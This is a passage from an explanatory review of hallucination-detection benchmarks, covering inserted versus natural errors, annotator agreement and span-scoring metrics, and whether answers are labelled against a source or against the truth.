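LettuceDetect and RAGTruth's detector were trained on natural errors that people had marked. On FavaBench, Mu-SHROOM and FaithBench, FAVA did about as well as LettuceDetect and was clearly behind the RAGTruth detector only on FavaBench. It fell far behind only on the old BBC summaries. The FavaBench result may understate FAVA's ability, because Huang and Lane supplied evidence that GPT-5 had retrieved, and this evidence may differ from that in FAVA's training data.

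FAVA scored much higher on RAGTruth itself, with 0.76 on summaries and 0.70 on questions. But most RAGTruth answers contain no errors, and Huang and Lane's averaging seems to give a detector a perfect score on such an answer if it flags nothing. FAVA's higher scores may therefore come more from leaving error-free answers unflagged than from finding errors.

Researchers also disagree about what FavaBench contains. Huang and Lane describe it as model answers with errors marked by people, and Chen and colleagues also list its errors as natural. Belikova and Rykov class it as synthetic, saying its builders injected the errors. If Belikova and Rykov are right, FAVA's poor score on FavaBench does not show how well it transfers to natural errors, though its results on Mu-SHROOM and FaithBench still do.

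MiniCheck, another detector trained on synthetic data, judged whole sentences about as well as the two detectors trained on RAGTruth. Its average F1 across the benchmark's six tasks was 0.63, and each of theirs was 0.64. On Mu-SHROOM, it scored 0.93 and they scored 0.89 and 0.82. Synthetic training data can evidently produce a detector that works on natural errors, at least when it doesn't have to find the exact words that are wrong.

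Detectors can also lose accuracy from one set of natural errors to another, as the winning system in the HalluScoring competition did. A drop in accuracy from inserted to natural errors is evidence against insertion only if it is larger than the drop between comparable natural datasets.

### What small edits can and cannot show

Defenders of insertion reply that HaluEval and MedHallu represent only one way of doing it. In both, a model wrote the whole false answer, so its habits could affect every word. A one-word edit to an existing answer leaves the other words unchanged, which gives a detector much less to recognise. The detectors trained on small edits in *Beyond Document Grounding* and *ToolHACE* had span F1 scores below 0.80. These scores can't fairly be compared with Mistral's 99.6%, because locating errors is harder than judging whole answers, but they show that training on a builder's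 edits doesn't necessarily make the test trivial.

Pandit and colleagues offer some indirect support. In a further experiment, they generated 50 false answers to each question and grouped those with the same meaning. The groups that detectors missed were slightly more similar to the true answer on average (0.715) than the others (0.696). An answer that differs from the true one by a single word should be closer still.

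Farrow and colleagues show how to make small edits to a model's own answers, so that authorship is a less obvious clue. OpenAI's o3 first answered a medical question. Two other models selected which of 13 error types could apply, such as a wrong dose, a missed contraindication or an unjustified diagnosis. All 13 came from published studies of mistakes that models make. If both models selected the same type, a further model added one error of that type and left the rest of the answer unchanged. A program checked how much the answer had changed, and another model checked that the error was present, medically relevant and fluent.

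Twelve reviewers with clinical backgrounds then examined 117 of the pairs, with two reviewers per pair. In 80% of their reviews, they said that the error could change a patient's diagnosis or treatment. They were unanimous about wrong doses and thresholds. One plausible error changed only a few words, replacing "like acetaminophen or ibuprofen" with aspirin in advice on pain relief for a child. Aspirin can cause Reye's syndrome, a dangerous condition, in children.

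Farrow and colleagues did not verify that o3's original answers were free of errors. When they checked a sample of pairs against web searches, 55% of the originals contained flagged claims. Some flags were probably false alarms, but others may have been natural errors in answers assumed to be clean. They also acknowledge that their inserted errors are less representative than natural ones. A list of documented mistakes can give a test builder the right kinds of error, but not how often or in what contexts each kind usually occurs.

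Another defence is that inserted errors set a minimum standard. A detector that misses a change from "expands" to "contracts" will probably miss the same false statement when a model writes it unprompted. On this view, a low score on inserted errors suggests that the detector will also miss models' own errors, even if a high score proves little.

The minimum-standard argument works for plain edits of kinds that models are known to make. It is weaker for tests like MedHallu, whose builders selected false answers that other models failed to detect. Such errors could be harder to detect than natural ones, so a detector might miss them but still work well in ordinary use. The argument also holds only if the inserted text is false. A detector that doesn't flag the true but irrelevant statement about vitamin C hasn't made a mistake about factual correctness.

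### A matched comparison

A direct test would run the same detectors on inserted and natural errors matched by field, question and error type. In chemistry, a builder could have several models answer the same questions and ask specialists to mark the mistakes. Suppose one model gives the wrong boiling point for a compound and another gives the right one. The builder would change the boiling point in the second answer so that it is wrong by a similar amount, then have specialists check the result without knowing which error was inserted. Both sets would also need the same number of error-free answers from the same models.

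Each detector should be trained separately on inserted errors and on natural ones, and each trained version should be tested on both kinds. If training on inserted errors improves detection only of other inserted errors, the detector has probably learned an artefact of the insertion. The comparison should also include untrained judges, because HaluEval's results suggest they may be much less affected by such artefacts.

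The ranking of detectors matters as well as their average scores. If every detector scores ten points higher on inserted errors than on models' own errors but the order stays the same, insertion is still a good way to choose between them, whereas a change in the order could lead a builder to pick the wrong one.

Suppose a detector catches 80% of inserted errors and 70% of natural ones. By the usual statistical standards, researchers would need roughly 290 errors of each kind to detect that difference reliably. At GPT-4's error rate in RAGTruth, they would have to check about 6,000 answers to find 290 with hallucinations, so they would probably need to include answers from weaker models.

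The SciHal competition may already have much of the data needed to compare inserted errors with models' own, because specialists labelled its altered and unaltered claims under the same rules. If the organisers still know which claims the model altered, they could rescore the teams' submissions separately on each group without new annotation. The two groups might still differ in subject or error type, and SciHal has no span labels, but the comparison would be much closer than the one between HaluEval and TRIVIA+.

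## Can experts agree on what is wrong and where?

The quality of a reference label depends on the judgement behind it, and two careful readers of the same answer can disagree in three ways. They may disagree on whether it contains an error. One physicist might accept "ice floats because it is lighter than water" as ordinary speech, while another flags it because density, not weight, determines whether ice floats. They may agree that there is an error but disagree on its type. Or they may agree on both and still mark different words. In the altered ice answer, a reader could reasonably mark "contracts", "water contracts" or "contracts by about 9%".

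Builders should measure disagreement about whether an answer is wrong separately from disagreement about where the error starts and ends. The first makes labels unreliable even in a balanced binary test, while the second affects only the span scores.

### Whether there is an error

The simplest measure is raw agreement, the share of items on which two annotators give the same verdict. Some of that agreement is luck. Two people who each accept 90% of answers without reading them will agree about 82% of the time. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

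kappa = (raw agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Fleiss's kappa applies the same idea to three or more annotators.

Wang and colleagues report a raw agreement of 72.56% for ReFACT. Kappa also depends on how often each annotator accepted an item. If each accepted 58%, which is close to the share of edits that passed review in the last batch, both would accept an item by chance 0.58 × 0.58 = 34% of the time and both would reject it 0.42 × 0.42 = 18% of the time. Chance agreement would be about 51%, and kappa would be (0.7256 − 0.5128) / (1 − 0.5128), or about 0.44.

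The 58% is an assumption, and kappa is sensitive to it. If each annotator accepted 75% of items, the same raw agreement would give a kappa of 0.27. At 85%, kappa would be slightly below zero. Test builders who publish raw agreement should therefore also publish each annotator's acceptance rate.

Careful preparation does not guarantee a high kappa. For *Do Androids Know They're Only Dreaming of Electric Sheep?* (2023), 17 annotators did a pilot round, the researchers studied their mistakes and rewrote the guidelines, and three annotators then marked every response. Their kappa on whether a response contained an error was only 0.39 to 0.55 across three tasks.

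Such figures can arise even when annotators are careful. In *SemEval-2024 Shared Task 6* (2024), the SHROOM competition, five annotators judged whether each output was a hallucination. Most votes were neither unanimous nor close to it, which suggests that the judgements were not clear-cut. The organisers reviewed 200 annotations from selected annotators and could reconstruct a reason for every one. Disagreement also depended on the task. Annotators often agreed that a translation or a definition was hallucinated, but rarely that a paraphrase was. The organisers caution that five votes per item are too few to rule out chance patterns.

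Annotators agree more when they can see what changed. For *Halluverse-M^3* (2026), two native speakers per language compared an original output with an edited version and judged whether the edit had introduced a hallucination, and of what type. Kappa was 0.79 for Arabic, 0.76 for Turkish and 0.74 for Hindi. These are good figures, but the annotators could use the original to find where to look. The figures are therefore little evidence of how well two people would agree on a chatbot's answer when they have no correct version to compare it with.

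Most of these annotators were not scientists, and there is little evidence on specialists. The kappa of 0.92 in HalluTruthQA-4K came from a review of finished work, and the 55% agreement between SciHal's specialists covered only disputed claims. Agreement between two specialists working independently on ordinary answers probably lies between these figures. None of the tests described so far had two specialists in the same science independently mark spans in the same answers.

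### What kind of error it is

Annotators often disagree about an error's type because of the list of types they are given. The swap of "expands" for "contracts" would probably be a "relation" error in FavaBench, a "predicate" error in FRANK (a set of annotated summaries), and an "evident conflict" in RAGTruth. Belikova and Rykov compared such lists and found that the categories overlap but don't match one to one. RAGTruth's types are based on how an answer relates to its source and how obvious the error is, while FRANK's are based on which part of the sentence is wrong. Annotators can't sort errors consistently if one list mixes these two principles.

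Some lists also include a category for doubt. FaithBench annotators could label a span "questionable", "benign" or "unwanted". This is more honest than forcing a verdict, but anyone who converts the labels to yes or no must decide how to treat the doubtful ones, as Huang and Lane had to when they added FaithBench to their benchmark.

A wrong type does less harm than a wrong verdict, since it affects only the scores reported for each type. If specialists keep confusing two types, the builder can merge them. The specialists should still record the type independently before anyone discusses it, or the builder won't know which types to merge.

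### Where the error starts and ends

Four scores show how closely a detector's marks match the reference, and they can give very different results for the same marks.

- Exact match gives credit only if both ends of the span are identical.
- Intersection over union (IoU), the overlap measure used for ReFACT and PsiloQA, divides the number of characters that both spans share by the number that they cover together.
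- Character F1 applies precision and recall to characters. It equals twice the shared characters divided by the two lengths added together.
- Containment, as Belikova and Rykov define it in their Span Coverage F1, gives credit if the detector's span lies entirely inside a reference span. Its precision is the share of the detector's spans that do so, and its recall is the share of reference spans that contain one.

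Suppose an annotator marked "contracts by about 9%" (21 characters) in the altered ice answer. Three detectors might then score as follows:

| Detector's mark | Length | Exact match | IoU | Character F1 | Containment |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "contracts" | 9 | 0 | 0.43 | 0.60 | 1 |
| "water contracts by about 9%" | 27 | 0 | 0.78 | 0.88 | 0 |
| "c" | 1 | 0 | 0.05 | 0.09 | 1 |

The detector that marked "contracts" arguably did better than the annotator, because the 9% is correct. It would still fail the rule that Wang and colleagues used, which requires an IoU of at least 0.5. Containment gives full credit to this detector and to one that marked a single letter, but none to the detector that added the word "water".

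IoU and character F1 always rank two marks on one item in the same order, since one can be calculated from the other. Huang and Lane therefore expect them to rank detectors similarly. But their averages over many items can rank detectors differently. For example, a detector that marks one of two errors perfectly and misses the other has a better average IoU than a detector with an IoU of 0.45 on both (0.50 against 0.45), but a worse average F1 (0.50 against 0.62). F1 is the better choice for rewarding partial success on many errors, and IoU for rewarding precise boundaries.

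### What Mu-SHROOM's annotators did

The best public evidence on error boundaries comes from Mu-SHROOM, the dataset behind *SemEval-2025 Task 3* (2025), a competition in 14 languages. The organisers wrote questions from Wikipedia pages, had language models answer them without the pages, and picked fluent, relevant answers that seemed to contain hallucinations. At least three annotators marked the hallucinations in each answer and were told to mark as few characters as possible. Because the organisers chose answers that looked wrong, the data are mainly useful for studying where people place an error.

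Even with a rule to mark the minimum text needed, the annotators' average overlap was only 0.49 on the English test set, compared with 0.87 on the Italian one. Agreement on this measure fell as annotators were added, and the English answers had about 11 each, so the gap does not prove that English answers are harder to mark.

Belikova and Rykov compared annotators' marks on 154 of the English answers, two annotators at a time, leaving out pairs in which the marks were identical or one person had marked nothing. Of the 6,280 remaining pairs, 1,403 (22.3%) were nested, meaning that both people had marked the same number of stretches and one set lay inside the other, as "contracts" lies inside "contracts by about 9%". In the other 78%, the two people had split the text differently, overlapped only in part or marked separate places.

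They then treated one annotator at a time as if that person were a detector, and scored the marks against those of everyone else. They built the reference in two ways: from the characters that more than half of the others had marked, and from the characters that at least one of them had marked (the union). The table gives averages over all the held-out annotators:

| Score | Against the majority | Against the union | One character per reference span |
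|---|---|---|---|
| Exact match (F1) | 0.29 | 0.07 | 0.01 |
| IoU | 0.56 | 0.46 | 0.03 |
| Character F1 | 0.65 | 0.57 | 0.06 |
| DetEval-1D | 0.57 | 0.24 | 0.01 |
| Span Coverage F1 | 0.41 | 0.75 | 1.00 |

DetEval-1D comes from research on finding text in images. It normally requires a match to cover at least 80% of the reference span and 40% of the detector's span.

The same annotators scored anywhere from 0.07 to 0.75 against the union of ten others' marks, depending only on the measure. Using this broader reference lowered exact match, because one annotator rarely marks everything in the union, but raised Span Coverage F1, because a narrow mark fits more easily inside a wide region.

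The last column shows the results of a test that Belikova and Rykov ran against their own proposed metric, Span Coverage F1. They marked only one character inside each reference span. These characters made up 3.1% of the reference text on average, yet the score was a perfect 1.00. Belikova and Rykov therefore recommend the metric only alongside a measure of how much text the detector recovered, such as IoU.

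Detectors can also be compared with the held-out scores. GPT-5-mini, prompted to act as a judge, had a span F1 of 0.64 on the English Mu-SHROOM data in Huang and Lane's benchmark, while an average annotator scored 0.65 against the majority. The small detector that Rykov and colleagues trained on PsiloQA reached an IoU of 59% on such items, compared with 56% for an annotator. These comparisons are rough because the scoring units and references may differ, but they suggest that the systems match the consensus about as well as one person does. A detector that scores much higher may partly be learning the annotators' habits.

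One team in the competition openly adapted to those habits. Kobus, Lancelot and colleagues (2025, *ATLANTIS at SemEval-2025 Task 3*) tried instructing Gemini 1.5 Pro to flag misspelt names, such as "Stoveren" for "Staveren", then dropped the instruction because annotators had often left misspellings unmarked. This was a sensible way to gain points, but it made the detector worse at finding a real class of mistakes. The same choice could be harmful in chemistry, where one letter separates "sulfite" from "sulfide".

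Disagreement can be worse in other material. *Vroom-Vroom at SHROOM-Visions* (2026) examined a related collection of model answers about images, in which three people marked each answer. Of the characters marked by at least one person, 80% to 86%, depending on the language, were marked by only one, so a majority vote would discard all of those marks. The reported causes include true details attached to a wrongly identified object and correct general knowledge that was hard to check, both of which are common in scientific answers.

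### Locating errors in medical answers

*MedHal-Loc* avoids disputes over where an error starts and ends by inserting the errors. For its main set, a language model altered one place in each of 300 medical statements that the evidence supported. The set has 75 statements for each of four error types: a swapped medical entity, a wrong relation, a wrong mechanism and an invented fact.

The test compares detectors that work with pieces of different sizes. One may flag a whole sentence while another flags two linked terms. A sentence is much more likely to include the error by luck, so *MedHal-Loc* compares each detector with a random choice among its own pieces. If an answer has four clauses and one contains the error, a random choice succeeds 25% of the time. The main result is the difference between the detector's success rate and this baseline:

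| Detector | Piece it flags | Success rate | Random baseline | Difference in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AdaTriple | Subject, relation and object | 39.3% | 36.0% | 3.3 |
| Entailment model on each clause | Clause | 62.0% | 41.7% | 20.3 |
| SelfCheckGPT | Sentence | 81.4% | 68.7% | 12.6 |
| FAVA | Span | 55.3% | about 18.8% | 36.5 |

FAVA's figures are not quite comparable with the others because they count any span it flagged, while the others count only the most suspicious piece.

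AdaTriple is the most elaborate of the four. It picks out medical terms, links them to a database of medical knowledge, arranges them into statements such as "bipolar disorder causes diagnostic instability" and checks each statement. A reader can inspect every step, which is why developers often promote such designs as explainable. However, AdaTriple's success rate was statistically indistinguishable from chance. This result is more credible because the researchers built AdaTriple themselves.

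They blame AdaTriple's extraction step. In 41% of the statements, none of the pieces it extracted touched the error, so it could not have located the error. When the error was the word "Norway", for example, it extracted nothing. AdaTriple was also poor at ranking the pieces it did extract. In the other 59% of statements, its top choice was right about 66% of the time, while a random choice among its pieces would have been right about 61% of the time.

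On detection, a version called AdaTriple+ came second, with an average F1 of 0.609 over five datasets, just behind SelfCheckGPT's 0.611. *MedHal-Loc* concludes that a system can be good at detection without being good at localisation. The conclusion is reasonable, but none of the detectors did very well. HHEM, which gives one verdict per answer, came third with 0.594. On three of the datasets it scored exactly 0.667, the F1 of a program that flags everything in a balanced test. AdaTriple+ may therefore not be good at detection either, even though it matched its rivals.

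The definition of success is also generous. A flagged piece counts as right if it shares one word of four or more letters with the inserted error, excluding common words. Numbers don't count, so an item whose only change was from 9% to 4% would drop out of the scoring. Five of the 300 items dropped out because no scorable words remained. A test for chemistry or physics, where many errors are numerical, would need a different rule.

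### When there is no phrase to mark

The smaller part of *MedHal-Loc* shows that agreement between models does not prove their marks are correct. On its 40 false answers from MedHallu, the three models' marks had an average F1 of 0.87 with each other, and their kappa on the type of error was 0.88, which is excellent by the usual standards. However, the expert fully accepted only one of the 18 spans checked and partly accepted another.

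Most of these answers reversed the source's whole conclusion. One answer about knee replacements said that the type of shin-bone component had no significant effect on alignment and that the design of the thigh-bone component was decisive. The study found the opposite. Three models can consistently mark the same clause even when that clause is not where the error is, perhaps because they learned similar habits in training.

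The evidence does not support *MedHal-Loc*'s broad conclusion that natural hallucinations in medicine are hard to localise. *MedHal-Loc* calls these errors natural, but MedHallu's false answers were written on request, and reversing a study's conclusion is an obvious way to make an answer false. The expert accepted one of 18 spans, so the true acceptance rate could be anywhere from almost zero to about 27%, and nobody can tell whether a second expert would have rejected the same spans.

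When questions ask what a study showed, test builders can check whether the errors have clear boundaries by asking specialists to correct each false answer with the smallest possible change. If the specialists have to rewrite the whole sentence, the item is suitable for testing whether an error is detected, but not for scoring how precisely its boundaries are marked.

### When the detector and the label disagree

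If a detector misses a marked span, the mark may be wrong. Huang and Lane investigated how often this happens in their merged benchmark, using GPT-5-mini as the detector. It found at least part of 7,542 of the 10,066 reference spans and missed 2,524 completely. On average, marks that were too long exceeded the annotator's by 23 words, and those that were too short were 31 words shorter. Many apparent failures were therefore disagreements about where a span starts or ends, although some of the differences are as long as a sentence.

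GPT-5.4 then sorted the missed spans by cause. It attributed 64% to labelling errors, 14% to overgeneralisation, 11% to unsupported details, 7% to facts credited to the wrong source or thing, and 3% to subjective language. If this sorting is right, about 1,600 spans, or 16% of the reference spans in the benchmark, have questionable labels.

The 64% needs careful reading, however. The category includes plain mistakes, such as marking text that the source supports, but also acceptable paraphrases, modest inferences, duplicate marks and stray fragments. People disagree about whether an inference is modest. Huang and Lane acknowledge that no person checked the classifications. GPT-5.4 and the detector also come from the same developer, and a judge that makes the same mistake as the detector will attribute the error to the annotator.

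Huang and Lane sorted only the missed spans. A better check would be to mix missed spans with found ones and have specialists judge them without knowing which are which. If the specialists rejected 60% of the missed spans and 10% of the found ones, most of the credit GPT-5.4 gave the detector would be justified. If they rejected similar shares of both, the labels would be noisy throughout, and the misses would be weak evidence about the detector.

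Huang and Lane expect differences in annotation style and quality to average out across datasets, leaving the ranking of detectors unchanged, but they don't test this. The ranking could change if one detector marks spans in much the same way as the annotators of the largest dataset.

### What helps

Written boundary rules come first. *Do Androids Know They're Only Dreaming of Electric Sheep?* gives a clear general one: mark the smallest text that someone would have to change to make the answer agree with its source. Mu-SHROOM shows that such a rule is not enough, so the guidelines should also settle the cases that are known to divide annotators. The rules in the last column are suggestions:

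| Case | Example | Possible rule |
|---|---|---|
| One wrong word in a true phrase | "contracts by about 9%" | Mark only the wrong word |
| A true detail about the wrong thing | An answer names the wrong compound, then gives that compound's correct melting point | Mark the name, and link the detail to it as a dependent error |
| Units and symbols | "4%" where the answer should be "9%" | Mark the number, and the symbol only if it is wrong too |
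| A misspelt term | "sulfide" for "sulfite" | Mark it if the result names something else |
| A reversed conclusion | The knee-replacement answer | Mark the whole claim, and exclude it from boundary scores |

Changing the annotation task may improve agreement more than refining the guidelines. In *Annotating Hallucinations in Question-Answering using Rewriting* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2025), 40 people corrected the 150 Chinese test answers from Mu-SHROOM in a word processor that tracked their changes. Four people corrected each answer, and the text they deleted was treated as the text they had marked as hallucinated. Raw agreement on individual tokens was 0.756, compared with 0.462 for the original annotators, who had marked spans. Of the tokens that at least half of an answer's correctors deleted, 58% were deleted by all of them. The equivalent figure for the original annotators was 15%.

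The comparison is imperfect because the two groups were different people, the rewriters had Google or GPT-4o while the original annotators had Wikipedia, and up to six people had marked each original answer, which makes unanimity harder. The 0.462 is also suspiciously low, since tossing a coin for every token would average 0.50. Part of the gap may come from how Liu and colleagues reconstructed the original votes from published percentages. But rewriting an answer requires producing a correct sentence, which is a natural way to discover that an error has no small fix.

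Rewriting an answer to correct it can also leave unclear where an error begins and ends. One answer named the wrong film as a director's debut and added that the film had won the Palme d'Or, the top prize at Cannes. The rewriter changed the title and deleted the sentence about the prize, although the film named in the answer had won it. Rewriting took about four minutes per answer, so it is practical for a test of 1,000 items.

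Knowledge of the subject also seems to matter. In the same experiment, participants with a background in computer science deleted about a fifth fewer tokens than the others. Liu and colleagues suggest that the others, mostly from the humanities, knew more about the history and art in the questions. This is a reason to match each annotator of a science test to a subfield rather than just recruit scientists.

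Several annotators should mark each answer before they see one another's work. Three is the practical minimum, because it permits a majority. The builder should take the vote in two stages, first on whether the answer contains an error and then on which words are wrong. If three specialists agree that the ice answer is wrong but mark phrases that don't overlap, a character-by-character vote alone would mark no text, and the answer would be labelled error-free.

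Someone then has to settle the disagreements. The annotators for *Halluverse-M^3* discussed theirs, while SciHal used a third specialist. Discussion is quick, but a confident annotator can sway the others, so it is safer for an independent specialist to decide after reading both sets of reasons. The specialist needs to be able to rule that an answer has no single correct label. Builders should calculate agreement from the marks made before this step, because the step removes the disagreements.

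Builders should publish every annotator's marks along with the merged label. Mu-SHROOM's organisers released the individual marks, a majority label and a "soft" label that gives the share of annotators who marked each character. Belikova and Rykov could not have made their comparison without the individual marks. Users of a test can also use these marks to drop items where annotators disagreed on the verdict, score a detector against a narrow or a broad reference, and report how well a held-out specialist does on the same items.

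## Should an answer be checked against a source or against the truth?

Three specialists can agree on every word of an answer and still give it a misleading label if the passage they check it against is out of date. Until 1956, biologists generally believed that a human body cell has 48 chromosomes. It has 46. Suppose the evidence for a test item comes from a textbook of that period: "Human body cells have 48 chromosomes, which carry the genes." A support test compares an answer with this passage, while a truth test compares it with the facts:

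| Statement in the answer | Supported? | True? | Support test | Truth test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chromosomes carry genes. | Yes | Yes | Clean | Clean |
| A human body cell has 48 chromosomes. | Yes | No | Clean | Hallucinated |
| A human body cell has 46 chromosomes. | No | Yes | Hallucinated | Clean |
| A human body cell has 44 chromosomes. | No | No | Hallucinated | Hallucinated |

A statement can lack support because the source contradicts it or because the source doesn't address it. The passage contradicts the figure of 46 but doesn't address whether chromosomes are made partly of DNA. Belikova and Rykov's scheme labels the figure "contradicted" and the claim about DNA "undetermined". With a yes-or-no support label, both count as hallucinations.

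### The case for each standard

Support is easier to check than truth. An annotator needs the passage and enough vocabulary to recognise a paraphrase, but doesn't need to know whether the passage is right. The label also stays correct, because the old textbook will always support the answer 48. And if a program is meant to answer from a fixed set of documents, such as one hospital's treatment guidelines, its users may want to know what those documents say, even where they are mistaken.

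Most users rely on answers being true. A chemist who asks a chatbot for a boiling point will use the number in the lab, and a wrong number can spoil the distillation even if a source supports it. Checking answers against a source also penalises true statements that the source doesn't contain, as it did with the journalists' summaries of BBC articles.

Valjakka, Mylläri and colleagues (2026), in *The Labeling Problem in Hallucination Detection Benchmarks*, measured how much the choice matters. They define the two standards as follows:

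- **Support:** an answer is hallucinated if it contains at least one claim that the reference does not establish.
- **Truth:** an answer is hallucinated if at least one claim contradicts the reference, or is a specific, checkable claim that is false.

Their truth standard still depends on the reference, so it works only if somebody has made sure that the reference is right. An answer of 46 contradicts the old textbook, so it would count as hallucinated under both definitions.

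In the experiment, three small models each answered the same 300 general-knowledge questions, and a person labelled all 900 answers for truth. Seven language models then judged the answers under different instructions. When instructed to check support, GPT-5.4 flagged 144 of Mistral-7B's 147 correct answers. When instructed to check truth, it flagged 40 of those correct answers and missed 17 of the 153 wrong ones. Claude Opus 4.7 flagged 28 of the 147 under the support instruction, so two strong models can respond very differently to the same wording.

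Most of the extra flags seem to come from true additions. When Valjakka and colleagues cut the added material from a set of answers, the share of correct answers flagged under the support instruction fell from 52.9% to 23.2%. This is an extreme case because the reference answers were short, and a full paragraph of evidence would cover more of what a model adds. A builder who wants truth labels but asks a model whether the reference "supports" each answer could still end up with a test that penalises detailed answers.

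### Correct values that look wrong

A scientific quantity can have more than one correct value, depending on how someone obtained it. Polat, Kurban and colleagues (2026) encountered this in *Grounded verification of chemical and materials reasoning*, which used a program to extract values from language models' answers and compare them with databases. For one quantity, the band gap (the energy an electron needs to break free and carry current through a solid), the reference values came from the Materials Project, a database of computed properties. The method of calculation underestimates measured band gaps by 1 to 2 electronvolts, and the language models gave measured values.

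For gallium nitride, the material in blue LEDs, the measured band gap is about 3.4 eV and the computed one is about 1.7 eV. A checker that has only the computed figure would mark "3.4 eV" as an error.

The program flagged 116 band-gap values, and 107 of them were correct experimental values. Polat and colleagues then graded the answers again, accepting a value if it matched either the computed or the experimental reference:

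| Property | Error rate with one reference value | Error rate with either value accepted | Fall in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Band gap | 34.6% | 0.0% | 34.6 |
| Formation energy | 33.7% | 31.3% | 2.4 |
| Molecular formula | 21.7% | 21.7% | None |

Band gap and formation energy looked like equally serious problems when the program checked answers against a single reference value. Formation energy is the energy change when a compound forms from its elements. Computed values are for absolute zero and measured values are for 298 kelvin (about 25 °C), but the two differ by only 0.11 eV per atom on average, within the 0.15 eV that the program allowed. Accepting either value therefore cleared only nine answers, and the models were still wrong about formation energies nearly a third of the time.

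The zero error rate for band gaps needs some caution. The paper does not explain the other nine flags, and if they were real mistakes, the rate should be slightly above zero. It also lists 175 band-gap values in the main run, and 116 of those would be 66%, so the flags and the 34.6% probably come from different sets of answers. Neither problem changes the main finding that nearly all of the answers flagged as errors were correct.

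A builder who had used this checker to label a test would have put correct answers in the hallucinated half, with spans marking the right numbers as errors. Polat and colleagues advise choosing the frame of reference before grading, accepting any documented frame where frames differ, and never "correcting" a measured value to match a computed one.

Accepting either value can be too lenient, though, because an answer that wrongly gives 1.7 eV as the *measured* gap of gallium nitride would pass. It is better to ask for the measured gap at room temperature, and to accept both values only when the question doesn't specify which is meant.

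### Missing conditions

As with the band gap, whether a statement is true often depends on a condition it leaves out. "Water boils at 93 °C" is true at an altitude of about 2,000 metres and false at sea level. A yes-or-no label doesn't record the condition, so one of two reasonable readings is counted as an error.

Even for a physical constant, a correct answer can disagree with the reference. The Sackur–Tetrode constant, used to calculate the entropy of a gas, has different values at two standard pressures. Polat and colleagues at first marked models wrong for giving the modern value because their reference used the older pressure.

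In *How Good Are Frontier Models at Physics?*, Ansari, Sun and colleagues (2026) had physicists audit six physics benchmarks and found many such gaps. One question in CritPt, a collection of research-level problems, asked for the lowest energy of a well-known model of a magnetic material but didn't give the energy formula. Two common conventions for the formula lead to answers that differ by a factor of four. The reviewer added the formula, which left only one right answer without making the physics easier.

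Repairing faulty questions like this keeps more of a test than excluding them. In CMT-Benchmark, a set of 50 questions about the theory of solids and liquids, the physicists found 30 defective questions and repaired all but one. In the physics part of Humanity's Last Exam, a collection of very hard academic questions, they excluded the faulty ones, which reduced the set from 202 questions to 116.

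### Abstracts and full papers

Support tests in science often use abstracts as evidence, as SciHal does, largely because abstracts are easy to get. For 412 cited papers, *DeepSciVerify* (2026) retrieved 94.9% of the abstracts but only 80.8% of the full texts.

An abstract leaves out most of a paper, so a true claim can look unsupported when checked against the abstract alone. *Benchmarking Literature Retrieval for a Model Organism* (2026), which covers research on the soil amoeba *Dictyostelium*, labels each claim by whether the cited abstract supports its details, supports only its core, or is insufficient. The evidence for one claim, about the amoeba's sensitivity to a signalling chemical called DIF, was in the body of the cited article but not in its abstract. A search program ranked the article 54th when searching only abstracts and first when searching full texts.

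Abstracts can also make a false claim look supported. *Less is More* (2026) cites biomedical research, including *A scoping review of comparisons between abstracts and full reports* (Li, Abbade and colleagues, 2017), that documents abstracts with inconsistent numbers, incomplete reporting of harms and conclusions stronger than the evidence allows. If an abstract understates the rate of a drug's side effects, a support test against that abstract will pass an answer that repeats the error and flag one that gives the rate from the full paper.

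The three *Dictyostelium* labels suggest that when an abstract isn't enough to judge a claim, the builder should look for the full text before calling the claim hallucinated. If the full text is unavailable, the builder should label the claim "undetermined".

### Revised findings and open questions

Some truth labels become outdated. Belikova and Rykov treat world knowledge as a reference with a date, so an answer is true or false relative to what people knew at that time. A builder should record the date and edition of each reference and recheck the labels when a new edition appears.

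A tolerance is enough for small numerical revisions. Polat and colleagues accepted a model's answer for a measured physical constant if it fell within the official uncertainty or the change between the 2018 and 2022 official values, whichever was larger, so a model didn't lose marks for giving a slightly older figure. A tolerance doesn't help when a finding changes outright, as the chromosome count did. The question then has to name a date ("as of 2026"), or someone has to relabel the item.

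Questions on which specialists disagree are harder still, because a yes-or-no label counts one side's view as a hallucination. A builder can remove such questions, as Bekhouche and colleagues did, or label them "undetermined" and leave them out of the balanced score. If the questions are kept, the builder can still report how often each detector flags them, because a detector that flags most open questions as errors would be a nuisance to a working scientist.

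The builder can also record separately whether the source supports a statement and whether the statement is true. Trained non-specialists could do much of the support labelling, leaving specialists to judge truth. The specialists would need to check supported statements as well as unsupported ones, or they would miss errors that come from a faulty source.

### When the model is right and the expert is wrong

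Models now catch some of the mistakes that specialists make when writing reference answers. *TheoPhysEval* (Chandra, Mahajan and colleagues, 2026) collected 50 unpublished problems from theoretical physicists who had already solved them. A typical problem would take a world expert about a day or less. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, with access to the web and software tools, solved 49.

At first, Astra seemed to have got several more problems wrong. When the researchers consulted the specialists who had contributed them, they found subtle errors in the specialists' own solutions. Astra's answer agreed with the corrected solution in every case. Knowing the model's answer may have influenced the corrections, but most of the answers were numbers that are hard to guess, and a physicist can check a derivation step by step.

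An automated check found unstated conventions in two other problems, but only after the final runs. Chandra and colleagues changed the grading to accept the conventions the models had used. This is fair to those models, but a future model could choose another valid convention and be marked wrong.

In a hallucination test, an uncorrected mistake in a reference answer would cause a correct answer to be labelled as hallucinated. If 50 of 1,000 labels were wrong for this reason, a perfect detector would score 95%, while one that repeated the specialists' mistakes would score 100%.

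As models improve, a disagreement with the reference becomes weaker evidence that the model is wrong. Ansari and colleagues traced the causes of 308 errors in the benchmarks they audited. Faulty questions or reference solutions caused 194, grading programs that rejected correct answers caused 95, and the model caused only 19. One grading program gave no credit for P/(3√6) because the reference solution was written as √6P/18, which is the same quantity.

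These proportions don't apply to benchmark questions in general. On four of the six benchmarks, the physicists looked only at questions that GPT-5.6-Sol had failed on every attempt, and faulty reference answers are bound to be common among those. Because of this selection, they could also have missed wrong reference answers that the model happened to match. Outside physics, an earlier audit by the research organisation FutureHouse, which Ansari and colleagues cite, judged about 30% of the chemistry and biology answers in Humanity's Last Exam likely to be wrong.

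Before finalising truth labels, a builder should therefore have several strong models answer the questions, and send every disagreement with the reference to a second specialist. The specialist should also see a sample of items on which the models and the reference agree, without being told which items are disputed. ReFACT would probably benefit from this more than a collection written by specialists, because it relies largely on community votes for its clean answers.

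### A proposal for expert-grounded tests

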